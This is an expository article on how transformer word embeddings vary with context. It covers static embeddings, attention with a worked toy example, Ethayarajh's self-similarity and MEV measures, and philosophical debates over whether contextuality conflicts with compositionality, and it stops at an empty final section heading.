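# Context dependence in transformer word embeddings: how it is measured and whether it leaves room for compositional structure

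## How static and contextual word embeddings differ

A word embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that represents a word in a language-processing program. In the early and middle 2010s, these programs mostly used static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, compute a contextual embedding for each occurrence of a word, based on the surrounding text. For example, "bank" has only one static embedding, but its contextual embedding can be different in every sentence that contains it.

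Contextuality is the degree to which a word's vector changes with its context. Some researchers hold that high contextuality conflicts with compositionality, the property that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which vectors they mean and how the model computes them.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

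Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook chapter *Embeddings*, give the example of "ongchoi", a borrowing from Cantonese. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is good with garlic and over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

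The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count neighbours. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "digital" occurs 5 times near "pie", 1,683 times near "data" and 1,670 times near "computer", which makes its vector (5, 1683, 1670). On the same three context words "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325) and "cherry" gets (442, 8, 2). The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

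$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Frequent words have large counts everywhere, so without dividing by the vectors' lengths, they would look similar to everything.

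Count vectors have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. Word2vec, the software that made embeddings popular, learns much shorter vectors through a prediction task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two versions. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. In the most common form of skip-gram, the vectors start as random numbers. When "apricot" occurs near "jam" in the training text, the algorithm adjusts their vectors to raise their dot product (the numerator of the cosine formula). It also lowers the dot product of "apricot" with a few randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". After training, engineers discard the predictor and keep the vectors, which typically have 50 to 1,000 numbers per word.

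GloVe, a rival from Stanford, fits its vectors directly to the co-occurrence counts of the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from ratios. "Solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam"; for "gas" the ratio is 0.085, and for "water" and "fashion", which do not tell ice from steam, it is close to 1. They then require the dot product of a word's vector $w$ with a context word's vector $\tilde{w}_k$ to equal the logarithm of the probability of finding $k$ near the word. Subtracting one such equation from another gives

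$$(w_{\text{ice}} - w_{\text{steam}}) \cdot \tilde{w}_k = \log \frac{P(k \mid \text{ice})}{P(k \mid \text{steam})}$$

which is about 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas" and near zero for the other two. (The finished model adds adjustable constants and only fits the equations approximately.) So the *difference* between two word vectors carries information about how the two words differ in use.

### Analogies as vector addition

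Differences between word vectors were already known to carry meaning. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) reported the now well-known result that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen".

It is easy to see what kind of structure would produce this. Suppose "king" were the sum of a vector $r$ for royalty and a vector $m$ for maleness, "queen" were $r + f$ with $f$ for femaleness, and "man" and "woman" were $p + m$ and $p + f$, with $p$ for an ordinary person. Then

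$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (r + m) - (p + m) + (p + f) = r + f = \text{queen}$$

The arithmetic works because each ingredient contributes the same vector to every word that contains it. The training does not specify $r$ or $m$, so if they exist, they are regularities learned from text.

Mikolov and colleagues tested static embeddings on 19,544 analogy questions, covering relations such as capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses. They accepted an answer only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. In their comparison of architectures, skip-gram answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones correctly. GloVe reached 75% overall a year later, with far more training text. However, the scoring is generous because the search for the nearest word excludes the three words in the question. Jurafsky and Martin point out that without this rule,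 the nearest word is usually one of those three or a variant of it. For example, if the question is "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the answer is "potato" or "potatoes" instead of "brown".

An analogy test could also reward vectors that don't encode which capital belongs to which country. If all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the cities in another, any country-to-city arrow points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to London. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) separately measured the shared direction between broad classes and the extra regularity of correctly matched pairs. They concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities. The king and queen equation also seems to reflect real structure, though the relationship is less exact than the equation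 suggests.

### Several senses, one vector

Static embeddings are limited because they give each word a single vector, even if it has several senses. Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega (2024), in *Contextualized Embeddings and Transformer Networks*, use the standard example of "bank", which has one vector for both the institution that gives out loans and the edge of a river. That vector mixes the two senses, and the sense that is more common in the training text influences it more.

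Linguists distinguish homonymy, where one form has unrelated meanings, as with "bank", from polysemy, where the meanings are related. For example, a "newspaper" can be a printed object or a company that hires reporters. Some authors, including Jurafsky and Martin, call both cases polysemy. The narrower definition is more useful here because a homonym could in principle be two dictionary entries that share a spelling, while related senses shade into each other, making it much less clear how many entries to make.

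Context also changes what a word conveys in cases where no dictionary would list a second sense. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) uses an example from the philosophy of language in which someone has painted a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" is true of the plant on some occasions and not on others, though "green" is hardly ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Pronouns show the effect of context more plainly. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road.

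### "Bank" inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores one learned vector for each. If "bank" is a single token, the model starts with the same vector for it in "The river flooded the bank" and "The investor bought the bank". Many models then add a vector for position in the sequence, but "bank" is the fifth word of both sentences, so its numbers are still the same in both. Other models bring in position at a later step and leave the token vector unchanged. Since occurrences of a word start out identical except for position, any grouping by sense that appears in later layers has to come from context. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base their method on this reasoning in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation in Transformer Language Models*.

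Context enters through attention, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe as at heart a weighted sum of the vectors of the tokens in the text. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ available to it, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

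$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. A layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix merges their outputs into one vector of the original size.

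A toy version with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Let the first number track water and the second money, and set "bank" to (1, 1), "river" to (2, 0) and "investor" to (0, 2). Ignore the other words, leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and let every token's query, key and value simply be its own vector. In the river sentence the update for "bank" goes like this:

- The scores are bank · bank = 2 and bank · river = 2. They are equal, so each token gets a weight of 0.5.
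- The weighted sum is 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5).
- The model adds this to the vector that was there before: (1, 1) + (1.5, 0.5) = (2.5, 1.5).

The same steps give (1.5, 2.5) for "bank" in the investor sentence. The two occurrences of "bank" started with a cosine similarity of 1, and one update lowers it to 7.5 / 8.5, or about 0.88.

What one word adds to another depends on both words and, because the weights must sum to 1, on the other words in the sentence. For example, replacing "bank" with "tax", at (0, 1), changes the scores to 1 for "tax" with itself and 0 for "tax" with "river", so the weight on "river" drops from 0.5 to about 0.27.

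After attention, the model applies a small two-layer feed-forward network to each position separately, with the same weights at every position. This step brings in no new information from other tokens, but it is non-linear, so it can respond to a mixture in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose the toy model has one feed-forward unit that subtracts the second number from the first and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit gives 1 for the river "bank" and 0 for the investor "bank". Adding this output to the water coordinate changes the vectors to (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), and their cosine falls again, to 0.81.

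Both steps add their output to the existing vector rather than replacing it. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, and contextual embeddings are read from hidden states. In the most common current design, the final sum is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. Real models also rescale vectors at each layer, which the toy leaves out. The original transformer of 2017 rescaled the running sum itself, so its final sum contains the token vector only in rescaled form. The original BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the largest GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers.

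Contextual embeddings do track word sense, at least in part. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, reproduce a plot of BERT's vectors for "die" in many sentences, where the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article form separate clusters. They add that the space does not divide into fully discrete senses. How far apart the senses are also depends on the layer. In a 2026 study of GPT-2 and two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, Marques and colleagues report that the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and came back together by the last ones. A plausible reason is that the top layers of such models serve to predict the next token, so their hidden states relate as much to the next word as to the current one.

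### Which words a vector can draw on

GPT-type models are causal decoders. They generate text from left to right, and each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. A mask enforces this by setting the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. BERT-type models are bidirectional encoders. They omit the mask, so every token can attend to the whole input. Predicting the next word would then be trivial, so these models are trained to fill in blanks instead.

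In a causal decoder, "bank" has the same hidden state in "The bank by the river flooded" as in "The bank by the station closed", at every layer, because the text up to that point is the same. Later tokens such as "flooded" can draw on "bank" and "river" together, so the model can still distinguish the two senses, but the vector for "bank" does not contain the distinction. In an encoder it can, because the vector also draws on the words after "bank". Marques and colleagues therefore warn that a low separation of senses in a causal model does not by itself show weak sensitivity to context; one has to control for the word's position in the sentence.

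### Token vectors, hidden states and sentence vectors

"Embedding" can mean any of three objects, and arguments about context dependence go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The *input token vector* is a static embedding, stored as a row in the model's table. Every transformer language model has one for each token in its vocabulary. It carries a fair amount of meaning on its own. Grindrod's list of the nearest neighbours of "horse" in BERT's table begins with "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "cow". A *hidden state* belongs to one occurrence of a token at one layer, and people who say that a word's vector changes with context are referring to hidden states. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) treats the input as layer 0 and uses it as the uncontextualized baseline for the layers above. A lot of later work adopted the paper's measures of contextuality.

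A *sentence vector* is a single vector for a whole phrase or sentence. One can compute it by averaging the last-layer hidden states of all the tokens. In BERT, one can instead use the final hidden state of the special marker token that starts every input, since that state represents the entire sequence.

Averaging static embeddings builds a sentence vector directly from its words but ignores their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get identical vectors. Hidden states already depend on one another before they are averaged. For example, the vector for "bank" already contains information from "river". The averaged vector might still equal a sum of fixed contributions, one per word and the same in every sentence, but this has to be measured. How much the hidden state of "bank" varies across contexts does not determine the answer. In the toy example, the vector for "bank" shifted because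 it took in part of "river", and such a shift could be the same in every sentence that contains "river" or different in each one.

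## Why context dependence is thought to conflict with compositionality

According to the principle of compositionality, the meanings of the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. The principle is much older than neural networks, and most formal semanticists take it for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets out the usual defence, which appeals to two facts about speakers, productivity and systematicity. Productivity means that speakers can understand sentences they have never come across. An English speaker will immediately understand a new sentence about book thieves preferring short books because they fit better in coats, but will need an explanation the first time the word "lugubrious" comes up. The obvious account is that the speaker works out the new sentence's meaning from words and rules they already know. Systematicity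 means that people who understand some sentences can generally understand others built from the same parts. For example, people who understand "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake".

The arguments from productivity and systematicity are inferences to the best explanation, and they have gaps. It is unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch", as systematicity would require. Chess notation is productive too, but "Nb5" specifies only that a knight moved to b5, and readers must have followed the game to know which one. The encyclopedia's 2025 revision adds large language models as a challenge. If these models handle new sentences without composing meanings, then productivity and systematicity do not require compositionality, and the main arguments for the principle are much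 weaker.

### Frege's context principle

Philosophers often attach Gottlob Frege's name to compositionality, but the logician also wrote in 1884 that words have meaning only within a complete sentence. For example, nobody can point at the number four, and people learn the word from sentences such as "Jupiter has four moons".

If this context principle means that words have their meanings *because* sentences do, it contradicts the view that sentences get their meanings from words. But compositionality as formulated above only concerns what determines what, and determination can hold in both directions. The meanings of all the sentences containing "conquered" could determine the meaning of "conquered", while "conquered" and its neighbours determine the meaning of each sentence. Word2vec is a rough illustration, since its training derives a word's vector from all the contexts the word occurs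 in, yet produces a single vector that one can add to others.

So it is a problem for compositionality if a word's meaning depends on the particular sentence the word is in, but not if it depends on the whole body of the word's uses.

### The tension in contextual embeddings

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) argue in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that language would be impractical if words had no stable meaning, yet the interpretation of a word always depends on the text around it. Composition therefore "requires some amount of independence from context", whereas contextuality "allows for general dependencies". In a transformer, all the tokens of a string jointly affect its embedding, so the vector for "a blue bike" may have no simple relation to anything one could assign to "blue" and to "bike".

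They conclude that transformer embeddings are *a priori* not compositional, meaning that nothing in the architecture forces compositional structure to exist, though training could still produce it. They looked for this structure in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that sums of vectors for the parts often approximate its embeddings well. They wanted such sums partly to reduce the number of vectors needed. Ten colours and a hundred objects make 1,000 combinations, but 110 vectors would cover them all if each colour and each object had its own fixed vector.

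How serious the tension is depends on what "compositional" demands. People use the word for at least three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. *Some function.* The representation of the whole is a function of its parts and their order. The function can be anything.
2. *Same contribution.* Each part contributes the same thing in every combination, and a general rule puts the contributions together without special provisions for particular pairings.
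3. *Additive contributions.* The contributions are vectors, and the rule is to add them up: $E(w_1, \dots, w_n) = c_1(w_1) + \dots + c_n(w_n)$. Each slot has its own set of vectors, so "dog" as subject may differ from "dog" as object.

"Half" illustrates the difference between the last two. It contributes the same operation to "half a dozen" and "half a score", but it subtracts 6 in the first case and 10 in the second, so its effect can't be reproduced by adding a fixed amount to the noun's number. An embedding that is not a sum could therefore still have parts with stable contributions.

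### Why the weakest claim is empty

Every transformer satisfies the some-function claim, because once its parameters are fixed, the same tokens in the same order give the same hidden states. This is also true of a network with random weights.

One might hope to get more out of the definition by requiring the function to work on the *meanings* of the parts. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that this adds almost nothing. Take any set of expressions and any assignment $m$ of meanings to them, however irregular. Then there is a second assignment $\mu$ such that, for all expressions $s$ and $t$,

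$$\mu(s \cdot t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu(s)(s) = m(s)$$

where $s \cdot t$ is $s$ followed by $t$. The first equation makes $\mu$ compositional, since applying the new meaning of $s$ to the new meaning of $t$ gives the new meaning of the whole. The second lets one recover all the old meanings.

The trick is to turn each meaning into a lookup table with an entry for everything the expression can combine with. "High" does the same thing in "high wall" and "high building", but the "high seas" are the open sea. In Zadrozny's construction the table for "high" simply has one entry for "wall" and a different one for "seas", and the idiom passes as compositional. (A less drastic option is to count "high seas" as a single part. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* allows this for frozen expressions such as "a lot of", because the principle does not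 dictate what the parts are.)

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, objected that Zadrozny's construction avoids the problem it is meant to solve. Given mild assumptions, an assignment of meanings is compositional exactly when replacing a part with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. A counterexample is a pair of synonyms that produce wholes with different meanings in the same surroundings. Zadrozny's tables for the two words have different entries for those surroundings, so the words are no longer synonyms and the counterexample disappears, though nobody has given a reason to think they differed in meaning. Westerståhl pointed out that a one-line trick has the same effect. If the new meaning of each expression is the pair of the expression itself and its old meaning, no two expressions are synonyms, so no counterexample can arise.

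In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Lappin and Zadrozny (2000) replied that no compositional assignment could give two words the same value if exchanging them changes the meaning of some sentence. They also proved that a version of the construction does give the same meaning to words that are interchangeable everywhere. In their view, asking for more adds a requirement that the usual definition doesn't contain. They seem right about the definition, though Westerståhl also seems right that a semanticist learns nothing from satisfying it this way. On either account, compositionality rules something out only after we settle what the parts mean or which rules are allowed.

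Zadrozny's own remedy was to restrict the rules, which he illustrated with decimal numerals. If one builds a numeral by adding digits at the end, the rule is always "ten times the number so far, plus the new digit". Zadrozny proved that if one adds them at the front, no polynomial in the two values works. For example, putting 3 in front of "5" gives 35, but putting it in front of "05" gives 305, although both numerals have the value 5. Letting the meaning of a numeral include its length restores compositionality, but whether that is legitimate depends on whether there is some other reason to count length as part of the meaning.

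Westerståhl's point about synonyms applies almost directly to language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a causal decoder almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states at the last token. The hidden state is a very smooth function of the parameters, so for any two prompts, either every parameter setting makes their states coincide or practically none does. The first case is ruled out because one can easily construct a setting that makes them differ. Random initialization avoids the rare settings where they coincide with probability one, and gradient descent does not lead to them. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state.

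If the meaning of a prompt is its last hidden state, then no two prompts are synonyms, and the model is compositional in the bare sense. But we can infer little about structure from this, because two distinct states can differ by a tiny amount, or in a way unrelated to the words the prompts share.

### Where the conflict begins

Context dependence first becomes a problem for the claim that each part makes the *same contribution* everywhere. In Zadrozny's table for "high", an extreme case, the word's contribution depends on what it is combined with. The attention formula allows a similar dependence. In the toy example, "river" got less weight beside "tax" than beside "bank", so it added a different vector to each.

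A table of this kind also cannot explain productivity. If "high" needed a separate entry for every noun, knowing what "high wall" means would not help in understanding "high fence".

One possible way to resolve the conflict is to treat the hidden states themselves as the meanings of the parts. Philosophers distinguish an expression's standing meaning, which convention fixes, from its occasion meaning, which it has in a particular use. "I conquered Gaul" has one standing meaning, but its occasion meaning depends on whether Caesar or Cicero says it. Either kind of meaning could be compositional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refuting compositionality for occasion meanings would require an expression whose occasion meaning varies while those of all its constituents stay the same. If hidden states are occasion meanings, such a case will be hard to find, because the vectors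 of the words also change with context.

However, the hidden state of "green" in a new sentence exists only once the model has processed the sentence at least as far as "green", so the model can't have used it to get that far. An explanation of productivity needs parts that are available beforehand, and in a transformer those are the input token vectors.

### Token vectors as standing meanings

Grindrod bases an account of meaning on this division between token vectors and hidden states. The account is part of a dispute over how much of what a sentence conveys comes from its words. Contextualists hold that what any sentence expresses can vary between occasions. For example, "The Netherlands is flat" is true in a comparison of countries but false by the standard of a snooker table. Some words, such as "she", need context to supply a value, which contextualists call saturation. In modulation,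 context changes what a word contributes even though the word's standing meaning doesn't require it.

Radical contextualists go further and hold that a word's standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a sentence is used to say. Eliminativists doubt that speakers store word meanings at all. On one version of their view, a hearer interprets each use of a word directly from memories of earlier uses.

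Grindrod assumes, for the sake of the inquiry, that transformers interpret sentences and that they do so in their contextual embeddings. On this assumption, the token vector serves as a word's standing meaning. Attention serves as modulation, because it changes practically every vector that passes through it, whatever the word. The theory is therefore contextualist, but Grindrod argues that it is not radically so, because token vectors and contextual embeddings are the same type of object, with the same number of entries.

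That is weak evidence by itself, because two lists of 768 numbers can hold quite different information. The contents of the token vectors matter more. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 token vectors of RoBERTa, a 2019 model of the BERT type, into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 that held mostly symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 as clear cases of grouping by meaning, with themes such as clothing, family relations and smell. They also compared the clusters with people's ratings of words. In 60 clusters, the concreteness ratings had a distribution that random groups of the same size would produce less than once in 20,000 draws.

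The two authors conclude that the model has a store of word meanings, which counts against eliminativism as a description of transformers. The labels were assigned by eye, so the figure of 67 is uncertain, but the ratings support the same conclusion. Neither result shows how much of this information remains after attention is applied.

Grindrod's account partly resembles semantic minimalism, the main rival of contextualism. Minimalists such as Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore hold that words have stable meanings that can form part of what sentences express, and Grindrod's token vectors fit that description well. The theories differ over sentences, because minimalism requires each sentence to have a fixed meaning computed from its words and syntax. In a transformer, the vectors for "Birds fly" change when the unrelated sentence "London is the capital of France" comes before it.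 Grindrod allows that those vectors may contain a constant sentence meaning, but whether they do is still an open question.

Words with unrelated senses are also awkward for the account. The nearest neighbours of "rock" in BERT's embedding table include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk". It is odd to call a point between the geological and musical senses the word's standing meaning.

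### The minimalist reply

Minimalists can grant that speakers use "The Netherlands is flat" to convey different things, but they deny that its literal meaning changes. For Cappelen and Lepore, the literal content may be what all uses of the sentence have in common, while Borg takes it to be what the sentence communicates when there is no modulation. Cappelen and Lepore also argue that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. Grindrod observes that an artificial system that worked in the radical contextualist way and still acquired linguistic abilities would be evidence against their argument.

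Minimalists can say that the painted leaves really are green, and that telling a botanist so would be misleading but true. They can also attribute the variation to the word "green" itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* describes how this works for "she": the sentence depends on the speaker's intentions only because one of its parts does, so the meaning of the whole still comes from the meanings of the parts. The "N" in a chess record can be treated the same way if it picks out a particular knight given the state of the game.

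So context-sensitive use is compatible with stable meaning, and a wide spread in a word's hidden states does not refute the minimalist. The spread may not even reflect a change of meaning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) presents a picture of word embeddings in which a word's proximity to other words, not its location in the space, represents its meaning. On this picture, a layer that rotated all the vectors together would move them, but each word would keep its neighbours and therefore its meaning.

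The reply does not identify a stable component in the hidden states. Token vectors are constant by design, so this is not evidence of what the later layers do. A minimalist about embeddings would have to find something in the hidden states of "green" that is the same in every sentence, or a fixed rule by which context changes them.

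## The case that context leaves no fixed vector for a word

Ethayarajh (2019) found that a word's vectors depend more on context in higher layers, and this finding is well supported. The study also reported that a single static embedding can explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings. That figure seems to leave little for a minimalist who looks for something constant in the hidden states of "green", but it almost certainly doesn't mean that the surrounding text determines nearly everything about a word's vector.

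In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, Ethayarajh uses the word "mouse" to explain the question behind the study. BERT could have one vector for the rodent and another for the computer device, and use context only to choose between them. Or it could compute a different vector for every sentence. A short list of static embeddings could replace the contextual ones in the first case, but no list would be long enough in the second.

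### The models and the sentences

The study compared 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo uses recurrent networks, which read the sentence one word at a time, rather than a transformer. It has two layers above its input layer. The input layer computes each word's vector from the word's letters alone, so that vector is the same in every sentence.

The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, a series of contests in which programs rate how close two sentences are in meaning. They are convenient because the same words appear in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh left out words that had fewer than five different contexts.

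### Three measures of contextuality

All three measures apply to one layer of one model at a time. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors that a layer gives to the same word in $n$ contexts. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of them:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(x_j, x_k)$$

It equals 1 if context makes no difference, and the more the word's vectors differ in direction, the lower it is.

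Intra-sentence similarity is a property of a sentence. If the words of the sentence have vectors $y_1, \dots, y_m$ with mean $\bar{y}$, it is the average cosine similarity between each word and that mean:

$$\text{IntraSim}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \cos(\bar{y}, y_i)$$

This helps distinguish two ways self-similarity can fall. The vectors for the words in a sentence might all shift toward the same general topic and become more alike, or each might change in its own way and stay distinct from its neighbours.

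The third measure is maximum explainable variance (MEV). Stack the $n$ vectors of a word as the rows of a matrix, and let $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ be the singular values of the matrix. Then

$$\text{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of the squared lengths of all the vectors. The numerator is the sum of the squared lengths of their projections onto a single direction, chosen to make that sum as large as possible. An MEV of 1 means that all the vectors lie along one line, so a static embedding could replace them up to a scaling factor.

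The toy model from the first section is enough to compute all three. After one attention update and before the feed-forward step, "bank" is at (2.5, 1.5) in the river sentence and (1.5, 2.5) in the investor sentence. The same update moves "river" from (2, 0) to about (3.88, 0.12) and "investor" to about (0.12, 3.88).

- Self-similarity of "bank": there is only one pair, with a cosine of 0.88.
- Intra-sentence similarity of the river sentence: the mean of "river" and "bank" is (3.19, 0.81). Its cosine is 0.98 with "river" and 0.96 with "bank", which average to 0.97. Before the update the figure was 0.92, so attention has pulled the two words together.
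- MEV of "bank": the best direction is the diagonal, (1, 1). Each vector has a squared length of 8.5, and its projection onto the diagonal has a squared length of 8. The MEV is therefore 16 / 17, or 0.94.

These raw values are hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated words are. If random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, as can happen in a strongly anisotropic layer, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors in different contexts are less similar to each other than the vectors of random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline from each measure, computed separately for each layer from 1,000 random word vectors. For the first two measures, the baseline is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts. For MEV, it is the MEV of a random collection of words.

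The toy model has three pairs of different words from the two sentences, with cosines of 0.06, 0.54 and 0.54, which average 0.38. The MEV of all four vectors together is 0.68.

| Toy measure | Raw | Baseline | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity of "bank" | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Intra-sentence similarity, river sentence | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| MEV of "bank" | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

### Context matters more in higher layers

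After adjustment, average self-similarity fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, most strongly in GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors for one word in two sentences were hardly more similar than the vectors for two different words. Ethayarajh called the vectors in this layer almost maximally context-specific.

For GPT-2's last layer, this description is partly a product of subtracting the random-word baseline. Random words there have a cosine similarity close to 1, and self-similarity can't exceed 1, so the adjusted value has to be close to zero. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, measured last-layer similarities on a large corpus with words labelled by dictionary sense. In GPT-2, occurrences of a word in the same sense, compared across different sentences, averaged 0.99 and random words 0.97. In BERT, the averages were 0.67 and 0.47. The gap is ten times as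 large in BERT, but it covers only 38% of the distance between the baseline and 1, compared with about two thirds in GPT-2, although rounding makes the GPT-2 figure very rough. Ranking the models by adjusted self-similarity is therefore unsafe.

The trend within each model has better support, because a method that doesn't use cosines gives the same result. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, computed about 12 million contextual embeddings in each of six models, a smaller and a larger version of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They split the total variance of the vectors into two parts:

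$$V = V_W + V_B$$

$V_W$ is the variance within words, the average squared distance between an occurrence of a token and that token's mean vector. $V_B$ is the variance between words, the spread of those mean vectors around the overall mean. If the vectors were static, $V_W$ would be zero. In every model, $V_W$'s share of the total variance grew with depth. Both parts measure distances from a mean, so an offset shared by all words cancels out and no baseline has to be subtracted.

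Ethayarajh attributes the trend to the upper layers' role in predicting the next word. But the models all date from 2018 and 2019, and a later section covers whether newer ones follow the same pattern.

### Words in the same sentence

Intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo, so words in the same sentence converged. In BERT it mostly fell with depth, though it stayed above the baseline. In GPT-2 it was close to the baseline in most layers, and Ethayarajh concluded that words in the same sentence were no more similar there than random words. On this reading, the transformers can adapt a word's vector to its sentence without making it resemble the vectors of neighbouring words. However, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that words in the same sentence grew more alike with depth in versions of Llama, a family of causal decoders, that researchers had altered to read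 in both directions.

The comparison with the baseline has a flaw here. The measure compares each word with a mean that includes the word itself, whereas the baseline compares two separate words. For $m$ vectors of equal length whose average pairwise cosine is $c$,

$$\text{IntraSim} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\,c}{m}}$$

If the vectors for ten words are all perpendicular to one another, in a space where those for random words are too, the baseline is 0 but the ten words' intra-sentence similarity is 0.32. If random words instead have a cosine of 0.4, and the ten words are exactly as similar to one another as random words are, their intra-sentence similarity is 0.68, which is 0.28 above the baseline. In ELMo and BERT, the values after subtracting the baseline were above 0.20 in all but one layer, which is about what one should expect from sentences whose words are no more alike than random words.

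The excess also shrinks as the baseline rises, so the decline in BERT may partly reflect growing anisotropy. The rise in ELMo is more reliable because it goes against this bias. The formula assumes vectors of equal length. BERT's architecture holds its hidden states to a common length but GPT-2's does not, so the formula may not apply to GPT-2, where a value near the baseline would suggest that words in the same sentence are *less* alike than random ones.

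### Is the model choosing from a list of senses?

Ethayarajh found that the vectors of stopwords, the common function words, are among the most variable across contexts. In ELMo, the five words with the lowest average self-similarity were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". None of these is ambiguous in the way "mouse" is, but they occur in all sorts of sentences. If a model stored one vector per sense and used context only to pick one, the vectors of words with few senses should hardly vary. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation more than the number of its senses does, and that the models therefore do not assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors.

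Differences in sense explain little of the variation in "and" or "the", though they may explain more for "to" and "of". "To" marks an infinitive in "to run" and a direction in "to Paris", and dictionaries list many uses of "of". The sense-labelled data that Wang and Zhang used provides more direct evidence, because it holds the sense constant. In BERT, the adjective "pictorial", always in the sense of consisting of pictures, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.384 across its contexts. "Neurotic" had 0.386, though two of the three example sentences concern neurotic symptoms and the third concerns neurotic disorders. Random words averaged 0.47 in BERT's last layer. A model that looked up a single vector for each sense would score 1 on both words.

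Those are the extreme cases, and Wang and Zhang conclude that overall, senses are fairly consistent across contexts. At the other extreme, "microscopically" scored 0.996, "petitioner" 0.991 and "second" (as in "secondly") 0.985, and each of these words comes first in all its example sentences. Wang and Zhang found more generally that words at the start of a sentence have similar vectors, which they call position bias. So the models do more than select a sense, but some of the remaining variation comes from the word's position and has little to do with its meaning.

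### A good static vector from a contextual model

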